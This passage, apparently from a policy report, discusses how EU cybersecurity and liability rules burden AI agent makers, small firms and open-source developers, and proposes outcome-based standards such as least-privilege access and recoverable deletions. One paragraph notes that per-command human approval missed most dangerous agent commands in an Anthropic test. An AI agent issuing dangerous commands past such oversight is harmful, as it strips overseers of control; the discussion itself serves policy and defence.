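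Businesses object to the work the new rules create. DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of commerce, argues that burden-of-proof provisions in the German liability bill go further than the directive requires and would create disproportionate bureaucracy. Jones, in *Cyber resilience reporting*, warns that the engineers who write the 24-hour notice are often the same people trying to fix the flaw. He works for Tanium, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerable devices. ComplexDiscovery adds that the EU's reporting platform launched without a way to file automatically, so someone has to complete each report by hand.

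The first report need only include the information available at the time, so it needn't take long. Preparing a product for sale is likely to cost more. If compliance costs €100,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with €1 million in sales but 0.01% for one with €1 billion. Small makers can get training and help with testing, and the EU may let the smallest use simpler paperwork. If the rules still drove small makers out of the market, more customers would depend on the same few suppliers, and a single failure could affect more of them.

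Open-source developers have a stronger objection to liability, because many of them earn nothing from their software. The liability directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's library into a paid agent and a defect in the library causes harm, the injured person can claim from the company but not from the volunteer. The cost therefore falls on the company, which earns money from the agent and can decide whether to use the library.

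The Cyber Resilience Act also imposes lighter duties on open source. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that organisations supporting open-source projects must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. It may be harder to tell which rules apply to projects that combine free code with a paid service, as LiteLLM does.

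Rules could also make companies use security methods that no longer work well. If regulators had required human approval for every command, companies could have complied with a measure that missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and they might have had less reason to develop a better one.

EU lawmakers tried to avoid this by describing results instead of methods. The Cyber Resilience Act requires security appropriate to the risks, and the liability directive refers to the safety people may expect. This flexible wording leaves makers unsure whether they have done enough. Detailed technical standards would help, but the ones makers need to assess their own products under the Act are not yet available.

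Those standards could reduce the risk by setting requirements that don't depend on a particular defence. For example, they could require that an agent has only the access its task needs, and that its owner can recover anything it deletes. A maker could meet both requirements with today's methods and replace those methods later without waiting for a new standard.
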